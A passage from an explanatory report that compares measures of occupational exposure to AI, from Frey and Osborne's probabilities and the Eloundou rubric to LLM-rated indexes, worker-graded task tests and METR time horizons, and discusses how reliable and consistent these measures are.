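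Frey and Osborne's middle group is hard to interpret because their classifier gives a probability of automation of about one half to any occupation very different from all 70 labeled ones. Some jobs may therefore be in this group because they are unlike the labeled occupations, rather than because they are moderately hard to automate.

### The same question asked of tasks

People with the same job title often do different tasks, and a single rating for the whole occupation misses these differences. In *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries*, Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2016) used PIAAC, a survey of adults' skills in which workers reported what they did at work. They estimated how Frey and Osborne's scores varied with these tasks and used the result to score individual workers' jobs. They found that 9 percent of US jobs were automatable, compared with Frey and Osborne's 47 percent.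 The average across 21 OECD countries was also 9 percent, with a low of 6 percent in Korea and a high of 12 percent in Austria.

The share of jobs at high risk fell because even in high-risk occupations, workers do some things that are hard to automate, such as dealing with people face to face. Suppose an occupation with 100 workers scores 0.8, above the 0.7 cut-off for high risk. If we rate the whole occupation, all 100 jobs are at high risk. But if 85 of the workers also advise clients in person, and this lowers their own scores to 0.6, only 15 jobs remain at high risk, even though the estimate of what machines can do hasn't changed.

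Arntz and colleagues used scores based on Frey and Osborne's labels, so their 9 percent figure is not an independent check on those labels. It is also the share of jobs above a cut-off, so a job in which machines could do half the work is not counted. As in Frey and Osborne's estimates, less qualified workers have the most automatable jobs. Arntz and colleagues warn against reading even the lower figure as a forecast of job losses, partly because workers can switch to other tasks.

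### Patents, benchmarks and a checklist

Webb (2019), in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on the Labor Market*, scored tasks using the text of patents instead of asking experts. He extracted verb-noun pairs from patents and looked for similar pairs in O\*NET's task descriptions. If AI patents often mention diagnosing conditions, for example, a doctor's task of diagnosing a patient's condition gets a high score. According to Brookings' *How patents can tell us what jobs AI is poised to disrupt*, he compiled 8,000 pairs from 16,400 patents.

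Webb could score the same occupations for other technologies by changing the set of patents. Low-wage jobs were most exposed to robots, middle-wage jobs to software, and high-wage nonroutine jobs to AI. The AI result nearly reverses the order that Frey and Osborne expected. Patents are useful for looking ahead because they show what inventors are working on, but they also include inventions that never work or sell.

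*Occupational, industry, and geographic exposure to artificial intelligence* (Felten, Raj and Seamans, 2021) bases its exposure scores on AI benchmarks. According to Epoch AI, the researchers took areas in which the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, had tracked AI's progress, and asked crowd workers how closely each was related to the abilities in O\*NET, such as written comprehension or manual dexterity. An occupation's score is the average over its abilities, weighted by how much each matters in the job. In an earlier version, the researchers had drawn the links themselves. In 2023 they repeated the exercise for language modeling and image generation.

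This method scores occupations by the abilities they require, rather than by their tasks. Two occupations that need the same abilities to the same degree get the same score, even if one involves writing reports alone and the other involves explaining them to worried patients. The implied order of automation puts jobs that depend on reading, writing and reasoning ahead of those that depend on strength and coordination.

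In 2018, Brynjolfsson, Mitchell and Rock designed a 23-item checklist to measure "suitability for machine learning". Crowd workers used it to rate O\*NET's work activities, which are broader than tasks and often shared by many occupations. The resulting occupation scores were very close together, ranging from 2.60 to 3.55 with a standard deviation of 0.18 across the 750 occupations that a later study compared. Most jobs seem to combine suitable and unsuitable work, so it is hard to say which jobs would be automated first.

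### Halving the time a task takes

Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*, which appeared in the journal *Science* in 2024, designed a rubric for language models. They define a task as exposed if access to a language model, or to software built on one, would at least halve the time a worker needs for it without lowering the quality. Raters had to imagine a model that reads and writes text, handles up to 2,000 words of input and knows nothing about the past year unless the user supplies it. They gave each task one of four labels:

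| Label | When it applies | Example from the rubric |
|---|---|---|
| E0 | The model would not halve the time, or quality would fall | Adjusting, cleaning or repairing products that failed inspection |
| E1 | The model alone, through a chat window, could halve the time | Applying theoretical expertise to create new computer technology |
| E2 | The model alone could not, but software built on it could | Prescribing medication for allergies |
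| E3 | The model could do so if it could also handle images | Reading text from PDFs |

People rated O\*NET's 2,087 detailed work activities and some of its tasks, and GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, rated all 19,265 tasks. To get a score for each occupation, Eloundou and colleagues combined E3 with E2 and took a weighted average over its tasks:

$$\beta = \sum_t w_t\,x_t, \qquad x_t = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{for E1} \\ 0.5 & \text{for E2 or E3} \\ 0 & \text{for E0} \end{cases}$$

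Here $w_t$ is the weight of task $t$. A core task has twice the weight of a supplemental one, and the weights add up to 1. The researchers gave E2 tasks half credit because somebody still has to build and install the software. The lower-limit score, $\alpha$, counts only E1 tasks, and the upper-limit score, $\zeta$, gives E2 tasks full credit.

The best-known finding is that about 80 percent of US workers are in occupations with at least 10 percent of their tasks exposed, and 19 percent are in occupations with at least half exposed. Both figures use $\beta$, which gives E2 tasks half weight, so an occupation can reach the 10 percent mark with no E1 tasks if a fifth of its tasks are E2. According to the human raters, only 3 percent of workers have more than half of their tasks exposed if they use the model alone, but up to 49 percent do if E2 tasks, which require additional software, count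 in full.

E2 also depends heavily on what the rater can imagine. The rubric gives this label to negotiating contracts, on the grounds that each side could write down its view and a language model could settle the dispute, although many people would have to agree to work that way.

The scores imply that AI would automate writing-heavy work first. Human raters gave the highest $\beta$ scores to survey researchers (84 percent), writers and authors (83 percent) and interpreters and translators (82 percent). Neither the human raters nor GPT-4 found any exposed tasks in 34 occupations, including dishwashers, stonemasons and motorcycle mechanics. Average exposure rose from 0.06 in jobs that need little preparation to 0.47 in those that usually need a bachelor's degree, then fell to 0.43 in those that need more preparation. Within an occupation, AI would presumably automate E1 tasks before E2 tasks,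 which need additional software to be built first.

Lund, Euyang and colleagues point out in *AI Exposure Scores* (2026) that studies aimed at policymakers still rely on these scores, although the scores describe what a model could do in early 2023. A task labeled E2 then because it needed recent facts or a long document might count as E1 today.

### Scoring data entry keyers by hand

Four of the nine tasks that O\*NET lists for data entry keyers are enough to show how $\beta$ works. Reading source documents and entering the data is a supplemental task. If the other three are core, the weights are two sevenths for each core task and one seventh for the supplemental one. The labels below are one reasonable reading of the rubric:

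| Task | Weight | Label | Credit | Contribution to $\beta$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compile, sort and verify data before entry | 2/7 | E1 | 1 | 0.29 |
| Locate and correct data entry errors | 2/7 | E2 | 0.5 | 0.14 |
| Store completed documents | 2/7 | E0 | 0 | 0 |
| Read source documents and enter the data | 1/7 | E3 | 0.5 | 0.07 |

The total is 0.50. Compiling and sorting gets an E1 because the rubric includes writing code to do work that people used to do by hand. Correcting errors gets an E2 because the model would need a connection to the firm's database. Storing paper documents is physical, and reading scanned forms requires image capabilities. Counting only the E1 task gives an $\alpha$ of 0.29, and counting every task except storing paper documents gives a $\zeta$ of 0.71.

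A single label can affect how an occupation is classified. If a rater decided that verifying data also requires access to the firm's records and labeled the first task E2, the score would fall to 0.36, and the occupation would no longer be among those with at least half of their tasks exposed.

The weights also affect the scores. Suppose that entering data fills 70 percent of a keyer's day and each of the other tasks fills 10 percent. Weighting the tasks by time raises $\zeta$ from 0.71 to 0.90, because the most time-consuming task no longer counts only half as much as filing. But $\beta$ happens to stay at 0.50, because entering data still gets only half credit. It gets half credit even though software that reads forms was already common.

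### Newer indexes

Some recent work keeps these labels but changes how raters assign them. Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors*, object to the common practice of having a language model label tasks from their descriptions alone, since the labels may reflect only the model's priors about the job. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026) describes an index that gives the rating model retrieved evidence about current AI capabilities and deployments. The model must base its label on the most time-consuming part of the task, and the occupation's score weights each task by its estimated share of working time.

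The International Labour Organization built an index for use across countries. Gmyrek, Berg and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI and Jobs*, asked 1,640 workers in Poland how far generative AI could automate particular tasks and compared their answers with those of experts. They used the results to develop an AI assistant that scored the tasks in the international classification of occupations. The index rates each occupation as not exposed, minimally exposed or in one of four rising "gradients" (Gmyrek, *Occupational exposure to Generative AI*). The gradient depends on the average score of the tasks and on how much the scores vary, so a job whose tasks nearly all score high ranks above one with a mixture. Clerical jobs are the most exposed. About a quarter of the world's workers are in an occupation with some exposure, but only 3.3 percent are in the top gradient.

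These measures all describe AI at one point in time. Dominski, Boes and Lee (2026), in *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes*, instead scored the same work against four stages of AI: machine learning before generative AI, chatbots, reasoning models, and agents, which carry out work over many steps. They first split O\*NET's 19,281 tasks into 99,157 subtasks. For example, they split preparing a tax return into gathering the client's documents, computing taxable income, entering the data, reviewing the return, talking to the client and authorizing the submission.

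Three language models rated every subtask at every stage. They estimated how much time AI could save, whether it could finish the subtask to a professional standard without a person, and whether a person would keep an advantage because of physical presence, trust, legal authority or tacit judgment. For a whole task, this gives three numbers from 0 to 100: the time saved $A$, the share AI could complete alone $B$, and the share on which people keep an advantage $C$. The task's score is

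$$E = \tfrac{1}{3}\,\big[A + B + (100 - C)\big]$$

This average mixes augmentation with automation. A task rated $A=80$, $B=10$ and $C=30$ scores 53, and so does a task rated 60, 50 and 50, although AI could complete only a tenth of the first task alone and half of the second.

The average occupation's exposure score rose from 12 before generative AI to 27 with chatbots, 36 with reasoning models and 45 with agents. Programmers gained the most, about 65 points, while workers such as dishwashers gained about 9. Programmers had gained 53 points by the reasoning stage and gained another 11 with agents, while miscellaneous office support workers gained 39 and then 19. An index with several stages can show office work catching up with programming, which a single score would not show.

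### Where the dates come from

Among the older measures, Frey and Osborne's comes closest to giving dates. They write that high-risk occupations could be automated within "perhaps a decade or two" and suggest reading the probabilities as a rough timeline. But the probability only measures the classifier's confidence that an occupation belongs with those labeled automatable. A job at 0.95 resembles those occupations more closely than a job at 0.75, but firms won't necessarily automate it sooner. Frey and Osborne also decline to predict how long engineers will take to overcome the remaining obstacles. Eloundou and colleagues make no prediction about timing.

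In a 2022 survey described by Epoch AI, 738 machine-learning researchers estimated when AI would be able to do every task in certain jobs. The median answer was about 10 years for truck drivers and retail salespeople, and about 80 years for the last occupation to become automatable. Conference attendees surveyed in 2018 thought AI could already do about 20 percent of tasks and would be able to do about 60 percent within ten years, but individual answers for the later date ranged from 10 to 100 percent. Neither survey covered enough jobs to show the order in which AI would automate tasks.

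Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement*, combined task scores with dates by adding an adoption curve. For an occupation in region $r$ and year $\tau$, their score is

$$\text{ATE}(r,\tau) = V(r,\tau)\sum_t w_t\,\text{CAP}_t\,\text{COV}_t, \qquad V(r,\tau) = \frac{L}{1+e^{-k(\tau-\tau_0)}}$$

Here $w_t$ is the task's weight, $\text{CAP}_t$ is how well AI agents can do it, and $\text{COV}_t$ is lower if the agent would have to hand part of the work back to a person. The curve $V$ starts low, rises fastest in year $\tau_0$ and levels off at $L$, and $k$ sets how fast it rises. Gupta and Kumar studied 236 occupations, mostly in offices, sales and health care. They estimate that by 2030, 93 percent of them will score at least 0.35 in the San Francisco Bay Area, which they call moderate risk.

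The dates depend entirely on the assumed curve, which multiplies every occupation's score by the same number and so can't change how the occupations rank. The scores are close to the cut-off. Gupta and Kumar single out credit analysts, judges and sustainability specialists, but these occupations reach only 0.43 to 0.47 in the Bay Area by 2030. With the curve assumed for New York, they would score about 0.33 to 0.36, so some would no longer be at moderate risk.

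The task scores are rough too. $\text{COV}_t$ falls if the task description contains certain words, such as "negotiate" or "diagnose". The task of consulting clients to resolve problems after a sale gets no penalty because its description contains none of these words. Gupta and Kumar acknowledge that the method misses such cases, and these misses may be one reason judges rank so high.

### What the measures assume about training data

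Frey and Osborne's reasoning, like frequency ordering, links automation to data, since they argued that computers were spreading to every nonroutine task for which large datasets became available. But when they labeled the 70 occupations, they asked whether computers could do the work if the data existed. Their scores therefore don't reflect differences in available data, which frequency ordering uses to rank tasks. Two occupations with the same nine ratings get the same probability, even if one produces millions of public documents and the other produces none. Arntz and colleagues inherit the assumption because they use the same scores.

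Brynjolfsson and Mitchell's 2017 paper lists conditions that make a task suitable for machine learning, and the later checklist builds on this list. One condition is the availability of large digital datasets that pair inputs with the right outputs. This made sense when developers usually trained a separate model for each task. A language model can learn parts of a task from text about something else, so a missing dataset is now a weaker reason to expect late automation.

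Webb's measure depends on how often words appear in patents, rather than in the material that models learn from. Data affects the measure of Felten and colleagues only indirectly, since AI can make measurable progress on a benchmark only if somebody has built the test. Dominski and colleagues count tacit expert judgment as a human advantage, which may partly reflect how little of it people write down. Schaal's index, which scores data abundance, and the RL Feasibility Index come closer to describing how a system would learn a task.

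The rubric of Eloundou and colleagues has no item for training data, but one of its examples relies on an assumption about it. A computer scientist's task of applying theoretical expertise is rated E1 partly because the model can learn that expertise in training as part of its general knowledge. The same reasoning would apply equally to rare and common specialties.

A town clerk's reply about a local bylaw would probably get an E2, because the rubric lists searching an organization's own documents among the capabilities that software could add. A rater can assume that software will find rare knowledge in private files, so the rubric doesn't place such work as late as ordering tasks by skill frequency does.

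## How far exposure measures agree

Early measures of AI exposure hardly agreed with one another. Epoch AI put several of them on a common scale and compared their scores for each occupation. Among the AI-focused measures, Brynjolfsson and colleagues' checklist and the earlier version of Felten and colleagues' benchmark scores agreed most, but their correlation was only about 0.28, so each explained 8 percent of the variation in the other. The other AI-focused pairs were uncorrelated.

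The occupations near the top differ widely from one ranking to another. Felten and colleagues' method gives high scores to genetic counselors and actuaries, the checklist to concierges and morticians, and Webb's patent measure to optometrists and power plant operators. Still, most of the AI-focused measures rated managers and professionals as more exposed than older measures of automation had. One exception was a 2019 survey in which Duckworth and colleagues asked 156 experts what machines could already automate. Its scores closely followed an older measure of how routine each occupation is.

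Epoch AI lacked the data to tell whether some measures were more accurate than others or whether the measures captured different things. It also left out the scores of Eloundou and colleagues, who had not released their data.

More recent measures agree much better. Ogut and Yin (2026) compared six in *Partial Identification with Multiple Nonlinear Measurements of a Latent Regressor*. Four came from language models applying Eloundou and colleagues' rubric: GPT-4, ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 2.5. The other two were Felten and colleagues' 2021 scores and Webb's. Across occupations, the scores from every pair of language models had a correlation above 0.88, and Felten and colleagues' scores followed the same pattern. Webb's were almost unrelated to the rest.

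### How cognitive a job is

Much of this agreement may come from something simpler than exposure to AI. Rai (2026), in *Do AI Occupational-Exposure Scores Measure AI?*, compared three measures across 773 occupations with an index of how much cognitive ability each occupation requires:

| Measure | Correlation with cognitive index | Correlation with Felten and colleagues | Correlation with Eloundou and colleagues |
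|---|---|---|---|
| Felten and colleagues | 0.85 | – | 0.86 |
| Eloundou and colleagues | 0.70 | 0.86 | – |
| Webb | 0.13 | 0.03 | −0.03 |

The first two measures also had strong negative correlations with manual ability (−0.91 and −0.83). Both give higher scores to better-paid occupations, but this relationship reversed when Rai controlled for cognitive content. Webb's scores did not have this problem, but Rai did not test whether they measure exposure to AI better.

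Ogut and Yin found a similar result without using any information about AI. They took 232 O\*NET ratings of skills, abilities and working conditions and calculated the single combination that best separates occupations from one another. This combination ranked occupations in almost the same order as Felten and colleagues' measure, with a rank correlation of 0.91.

The scores may still be right, because language models work mainly with text and an accurate measure would also put desk work ahead of manual work. But a forecaster can get that order from O\*NET without considering AI. An exposure score is useful if it also orders tasks within desk work. The measures agree much less there, as the RL Feasibility Index and Eloundou and colleagues' scores did when physical tasks were excluded.

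### One rubric, several language models

A single rubric can give very different results depending on which model applies it. Yin, Vu and Persico (2026), in *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, had three newer models apply Eloundou and colleagues' rubric to the same tasks. Mean exposure differed 3.6-fold, and agreement on the labels was as low as 57 percent. According to Northwestern University's *Should AI Be Measuring AI?*, which describes the study, one model rated 3 percent of occupations as high risk and another rated 51 percent that way. Claude 4.5 rated accountants as highly exposed, while Gemini 2.5 ranked them much lower.

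*Workers deserve more honest estimates of AI job risk* (Yin, IZA World of Labor, 2026) gives 14 to 51 percent as the share of occupations with high exposure. Other accounts give the same range for mean exposure, which fits the 3.6-fold difference.

Lund and colleagues report that the models disagreed most about supervisors and about jobs that combine cognitive and physical work. The models' ratings were more stable for purely physical or purely linguistic work.

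The choice of model also affected estimates of AI's effect on employment. Yin and colleagues compared changes over time in more and less exposed groups. In data on individuals, the largest estimated effect was 2.4 times the smallest. In county data, one model's ratings gave a statistically significant negative effect, while another's gave a positive effect that was not significant.

In Ogut and Yin's national data, ratings from all four language models gave negative employment estimates, between −0.20 and −0.26, while Webb's scores gave 0.02. Leaving out the COVID years changed their combined estimate from −0.24 to a non-significant 0.04, so the choice of years mattered more than the choice of language model.

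Yin told Northwestern University that the models' rankings barely correlate, which is hard to reconcile with the correlations above 0.88 in her paper with Ogut. Other evidence suggests that rankings are fairly stable. Henseke, Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Nine Raters, One Index*, had nine models rate 44 work activities in each of 25 groups of British occupations. The rank correlations between models ranged from 0.74 to 0.92, but the share of jobs scoring above 0.5 ranged from less than 0.1 percent to 38 percent.

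Models can disagree on many task labels and still rank occupations similarly. If one model is consistently stricter than another, their labels differ, but they may still rank occupations in the same order. An occupation's score also averages about 20 tasks, so some disagreements cancel out. Forecasting task automation requires agreement on tasks, and agreement on occupations is a poor guide to that.

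### How many workers count as exposed

*Who Counts as Exposed?* varied several choices within one measure. Seven open-weight models rated 18,796 O\*NET tasks using a rubric updated for AI agents. The most important choice was $\delta$, the credit given to E2 and E3 tasks, which AI can speed up only with additional software or image capabilities. Eloundou and colleagues set it at 0.5 in their main score.

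The table shows how many US workers, in millions, are in occupations with a score above 0.5. The calibrated index weights the seven models so that their combined score follows Claude usage as closely as possible, while the uncalibrated index weights them equally.

| Credit $\delta$ | Eloundou and colleagues | New index, uncalibrated | New index, calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.5 | 13.9 | 8.6 |
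| 0.25 | 10.5 | 23.9 | 16.8 |
| 0.5 | 36.2 | 39.0 | 30.1 |
| 0.75 | 61.5 | 46.0 | 38.0 |
| 1 | 74.1 | 48.7 | 45.0 |

The new index classifies more workers as exposed than the 2023 scores do when $\delta$ is low and fewer when $\delta$ is high, because GPT-4 put 41 percent of tasks in E2 or E3, while the newer models put only 12 to 24 percent there. The order of occupations also changes. The rank correlation between the calibrated index and the 2023 scores is 0.92 when $\delta$ is 0.5 or more, but only 0.54 when $\delta$ is 0.

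*Who Counts as Exposed?* argues that no data can settle the value of $\delta$, because $\delta$ is a judgment about how much credit unbuilt software should get today. In a forecast, however, $\delta$ becomes a prediction of how much of that software firms will have by a certain date. Setting it to 0.5 for every task is crude, since some of the software will be much easier to build than the rest.

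Calibration also affects the results. About 92 percent of the matched tasks had no recorded Claude use, so the fitting procedure gave half the weight to the model with the lowest ratings. Using another company's records might have produced a different index. *What Work Does Generative AI Do* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) reports correlations below 0.4 between every pair of four measures of actual use.

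### Evidence, more raters and human judges

One proposed remedy is to give the rating models evidence. Mouchel and colleagues supplied them with news articles and research abstracts about what AI can do, along with O\*NET's descriptions of working conditions. Changing only the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, changed more than 20 percent of the labels without this material and fewer than 1.6 percent with it.

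Giving models evidence that includes news coverage makes each one more consistent, but the models still disagree with one another. In *Who Counts as Exposed?*, a later paper by the same researchers, the mean ratings of models that received the evidence ranged from 0.21 to 0.37. The evidence mostly lowered the scores and did not clearly improve the ranking of tasks. It reduced the number of workers the uncalibrated index placed above 0.5 from 69.0 million to 39.0 million. News coverage is also biased, since companies promote their products and journalists write little about many physical jobs.

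A second remedy is to average several models. Henseke and colleagues describe a model's rating of a task as a sum of four parts, written here with slightly different symbols:

$$G_c(r) = G_c^* + b_c + v_c(r) + u_c(r)$$

Here $G_c^*$ is the true exposure of task $c$, $b_c$ is a bias that all models share, $v_c(r)$ is a systematic error of model $r$, and $u_c(r)$ is an error specific to that model and task. Averaging reduces the last two. Henseke and colleagues put the reliability of one model's ranking at 0.75, meaning that about a quarter of the variation in its ratings comes from the model and not the task. The standard formula for averaging nine such ratings gives

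$$\frac{9 \times 0.75}{1 + 8 \times 0.75} \approx 0.96$$

which matches their result. However, the shared bias remains however many models are in the average. The models may have learned the same beliefs about AI from the same articles, in which case their agreement is weak evidence that they are right.

A more detailed rubric may also improve agreement. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026) scores tasks for reinforcement learning and compares ratings from three models. Their ratings of occupations had correlations of about 0.97 in comparisons with the paper's main model, and their ratings of tasks had correlations of 0.87 to 0.90. These correlations are high, but they include physical tasks, which are easy to agree on.

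Human ratings may avoid biases that all models share, but the available ones are too inconsistent to be treated as correct answers. Mouchel and colleagues showed five people 200 tasks for which the evidence had changed the label, without saying which label was which. The majority preferred the evidence-based label 70 percent of the time and the other label 24 percent. The five were authors and members of their research group, so they were hardly independent. They also often disagreed, with an agreement score of 0.36 on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect agreement. Henseke and colleagues report that GPT-4 matched human labels 66 percent of the time in the original study. That is within the 57 to 73 percent range that *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* gives for agreement between newer models.

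### How fine an order the scores support

Eloundou and colleagues score each task 0, 0.5 or 1. About 45 percent of tasks score 0, 41 percent score 0.5 and 14 percent score 1. Two tasks picked at random therefore have the same score about 39 percent of the time, and in those cases the measure does not rank one above the other.

Finer scores only partly solve this. Henseke and colleagues estimate a single model's reliability at 0.75. If its errors are normally distributed, the model puts two tasks in the wrong order about 8 percent of the time when they are one standard deviation apart, and about 36 percent of the time when they are a quarter of a standard deviation apart, which is not much better than guessing. Averaging nine models cuts the 36 percent to about 14 percent. These calculations leave out any bias that the models share, so the real error rates could be higher.

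The nine models in Henseke and colleagues' study agreed on the broad order of exposure but less on some finer comparisons between occupations. All nine ranked physical strength and physical stamina as the two least exposed of the 44 activities, and they consistently put reading and writing long documents near the top. Higher-skilled occupations were on average 37 percentile points above lower-skilled ones, and no model put the gap below 31. But higher managers and professionals were only four points above the group that includes lower managers and clerical workers, and two models reversed that order. Media professionals ranked between first and fifteenth among 78 occupations, depending on the model.

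These scores can therefore support a forecast in a few broad bands. AI would automate writing and document work early and physical work late. Supervisory work and jobs that mix physical and cognitive tasks would fall in between, and their timing is the least certain. Within the early band, the scores give little reason to expect AI to automate bookkeeping before contract review, or the reverse.

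## How well current models perform across occupational tasks

Researchers can check exposure scores by giving models tasks from an occupation and asking people who work in it whether the results are good enough. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) report what they believe is the broadest such test in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*. Experienced workers made more than 60,000 ratings of answers from 41 language models to examples of 6,648 O\*NET tasks.

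### A test graded by workers

Mertens and colleagues started from O\*NET's 18,786 tasks and kept the 11,768 for which GPT-4 estimated that a language model could save at least 10% of the time. GPT-5 then wrote examples of each task, each about 150 words long. Each example had to include all the information needed and ask only for text. The models, released between June 2023 and August 2025, had to answer in at most 700 words.

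The raters had worked in the occupation for at least six months. Each read five models' answers to one example, without knowing that AI had written them, and scored them from 1 to 9 according to how a manager would view them. A score of 4 to 6 meant the answer was useful after editing, which amounts to augmentation. A 7 meant it was barely adequate without edits, an 8 that it matched an average worker's answer, and a 9 that it was better than an average worker's. Across all models, 60 percent of answers scored at least 7, 49.7 percent at least 8, and 27 percent scored 9. Online raters can be careless, and Mertens and colleagues discarded and replaced about 43 percent of the data they first collected.

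The study's task selection limits what its results can show about the order of automation. The screening removed 37 percent of O\*NET's tasks, including those that are mainly physical. Frequency ordering and most exposure scores both place physical tasks late, and the study can't test that shared prediction, the broadest they make. GPT-4 may also have wrongly removed some desk tasks, in which case the results don't show how models perform on them.

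The rule that each example contain all the information needed matters just as much, because it removes the rare knowledge that would hold a task back under the bridging rule. The town clerk's letter, for instance, would come with the text of the bylaw. So if success varies little between tasks, that is weak evidence against frequency ordering.

### Crashing waves and rising tides

Mertens and colleagues contrast two ways models could improve. In a "crashing wave", success falls steeply as tasks get longer, so each new generation of models goes from nearly always failing to nearly always succeeding at tasks of a certain length. Workers who do tasks of that length get little warning. In a "rising tide", success falls only gently with length, and each new generation does somewhat better on all tasks.

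They fitted a curve to the ratings, counting a score of 7 or more as success:

$$\Pr(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}, \qquad z = 1.02 - 0.27\,\log_{10} T$$

Here $T$ is the rater's estimate of the minutes a person would need, and $z$ is the logarithm of the odds of success. The curve gives 69 percent for a task that takes a person six minutes, 63 percent for one hour, 57 percent for ten hours and 50 percent for 100 hours. Success falls gradually as tasks get longer, which is the "rising tide" pattern. But task length is a very weak predictor of whether a particular answer will pass. A measure of fit that would be 1 for perfect prediction was only 0.005.

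Such a small decline is hard to reconcile with the idea that longer tasks need many more skills. The earlier illustration assumed that a model had nine in ten of the skills that jobs require and failed any task that needed a skill it lacked. Under that assumption, success rates of 63 percent on one-hour tasks and 57 percent on ten-hour tasks would mean the tasks need about 4.4 and 5.4 skills, a difference of only one. More likely, the examples left out much of what makes long tasks long. Someone who spends a week on a report may spend most of it finding the facts and talking to colleagues, but the models received the facts in a paragraph. Mertens and colleagues acknowledge that their examples exclude repeated exchanges with other people and work with files and software.

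### Success by job family

The models did better in some job families than in others, and the table shows 10 of the 22. The slope is the change in the log-odds of success when a task takes ten times as long.

| Job family | Success (%) | Average duration (hours) | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installation, maintenance and repair | 69.0 | 5.1 | 0.06 |
| Construction and extraction | 68.4 | 12.1 | −0.04 |
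| Healthcare support | 68.0 | 1.3 | 0.05 |
| Office and administrative support | 63.9 | 3.2 | −0.14 |
| Sales | 62.6 | 4.8 | −0.18 |
| Education and library work | 61.0 | 7.5 | −0.15 |
| Management | 56.0 | 16.8 | −0.28 |
| Business and financial operations | 55.6 | 13.7 | −0.18 |
| Computer and mathematical | 55.6 | 20.2 | −0.29 |
| Legal | 49.8 | 10.1 | 0.07 |

This ranking appears to nearly reverse the order that exposure scores imply, with builders and mechanics at the top and programmers and lawyers near the bottom. But the figures cover only the written part of each job. A mechanic's written work might be a note to a customer about a repair, while a lawyer's might be a contract clause, and GPT-5 set each example at the level of an experienced worker in that occupation. The table therefore suggests that the written work in manual jobs is easier for a language model than the written work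 in professional jobs, not that AI will automate repair work before legal work.

None of the proposed orders clearly explains the pattern. Programmers leave far more public text than builders do, yet the models did worse on computer work than on construction, so the amount of text about an occupation is a poor predictor here. Skill frequency could still explain the results if the skills needed for a mechanic's note are more common in text than those needed for a software design, but nobody has measured them. Duration is also a poor predictor, because construction tasks took longer than legal ones on average and the models did much better on them. Ordering tasks by verifiability would put programming well ahead of finance, but the two families have the same success rate. This comparison is a little unfair to programming, because the raters read the answers and could not run them.

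The legal figure comes from only 600 ratings by about 120 people, so part of its five-point gap to the next-lowest family may be chance. The effect of task length also varied by family. In 11 of the 22 families, success was 3.5 to 9.7 percentage points lower on tasks that took ten times as long, while Mertens and colleagues detected no decline in the other 11.

### Larger models and newer models

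Mertens and colleagues' 41 models varied in both size and age, so they could separate gains from larger models from gains from newer ones, which usually come together. Their coefficients imply that models with more than 100 billion parameters beat smaller ones by about 10 percentage points on tasks that take a person six minutes, but only about 5 points on tasks that take 100 hours. Models from 2025 beat older ones by 8 or 9 points at both lengths.

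Frequency ordering describes what a network gains from more parameters and data in pretraining, and in this test extra size helped least with the longest tasks. Mertens and colleagues suggest that a model may need further training, perhaps reinforcement learning, to combine the parts of a long task. This would fit Michaud's guess that reinforcement learning adds skills that are hard to learn but widely useful. The evidence is indirect because newer models differ from older ones in data, algorithms and reinforcement learning all at once, and the study can't show which of these made the difference.

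### The extrapolation to 2030

For the best models of each period, the odds of success grew about 1.5-fold a year. On tasks that take a person an hour and a half, the success rate rose from 60 percent in the second quarter of 2024 to more than 70 percent in the third quarter of 2025. If the odds keep growing at that rate, success rates on most of the tasks in the study would reach 88 to 97 percent by 2030, with the longest tasks at the lower end. The projected rates are 85 to 96 percent for work as good as an average worker's and 78 to 91 percent for better work.

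The projection assumes that the yearly gain stays constant and the curve keeps its shape. A different formula for the curve gave similar numbers. Mertens and colleagues call the projection an upper bound, since computing costs, slower algorithmic progress and the physical limits of hardware could all slow improvement in models. They also stress that it covers capability on text tasks, not adoption.

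The newest model in the study dates from August 2025, so the first part of the projection period has already passed. The same equation predicts that the best models of December 2026 will reach about 81 percent on the hour-and-a-half tasks. New ratings could test that directly.

### Time horizons on software tasks

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has tracked how success varies with task length for longer, and on its tasks success falls much more steeply as length increases. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50 percent time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which the model is predicted to succeed half the time. The time horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the model works. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can check the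 results.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) reported that OpenAI's o3 had a time horizon of about 110 minutes and that horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 later reached about five hours and Claude Opus 4.6 about twelve, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities again*. By then METR was running out of tasks long enough to test such models. When METR (2026) enlarged its task collection in January, it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the times for the rest. In May it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

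METR added much longer tasks in November, in an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can finish doubles every 3.6 months.

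Mertens and colleagues fitted their own curve to METR's original data and got a slope of −1.08, four times as steep as the −0.27 in their survey. Starting from 60 percent success, a task ten times as long brings the rate down to about 34 percent on METR's slope and about 53 percent on the survey's. Software work in METR's tests therefore looks more like a crashing wave, with success falling steeply as tasks get longer. The slope was still −0.99 when they left out METR's very short tasks. Errors in the raters' estimates of duration could flatten the survey's curve, but the typical estimate would have to be off by a factor of 5.5 to explain the difference. They think the kind of work matters more, since a software task usually has a definite right answer, whereas an ordinary office request can have many acceptable answers.

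The steepness of the curve also affects what a doubling time means. Mertens and colleagues' doubling time of 2.7 months suggests even faster progress than METR's, but their curve is nearly flat, so a small rise in success moves the horizon a long way. The yearly gain they measured makes the feasible task about 22 times longer on their slope, but would make it only 2.4 times longer on METR's. They therefore prefer to report changes in success rates.

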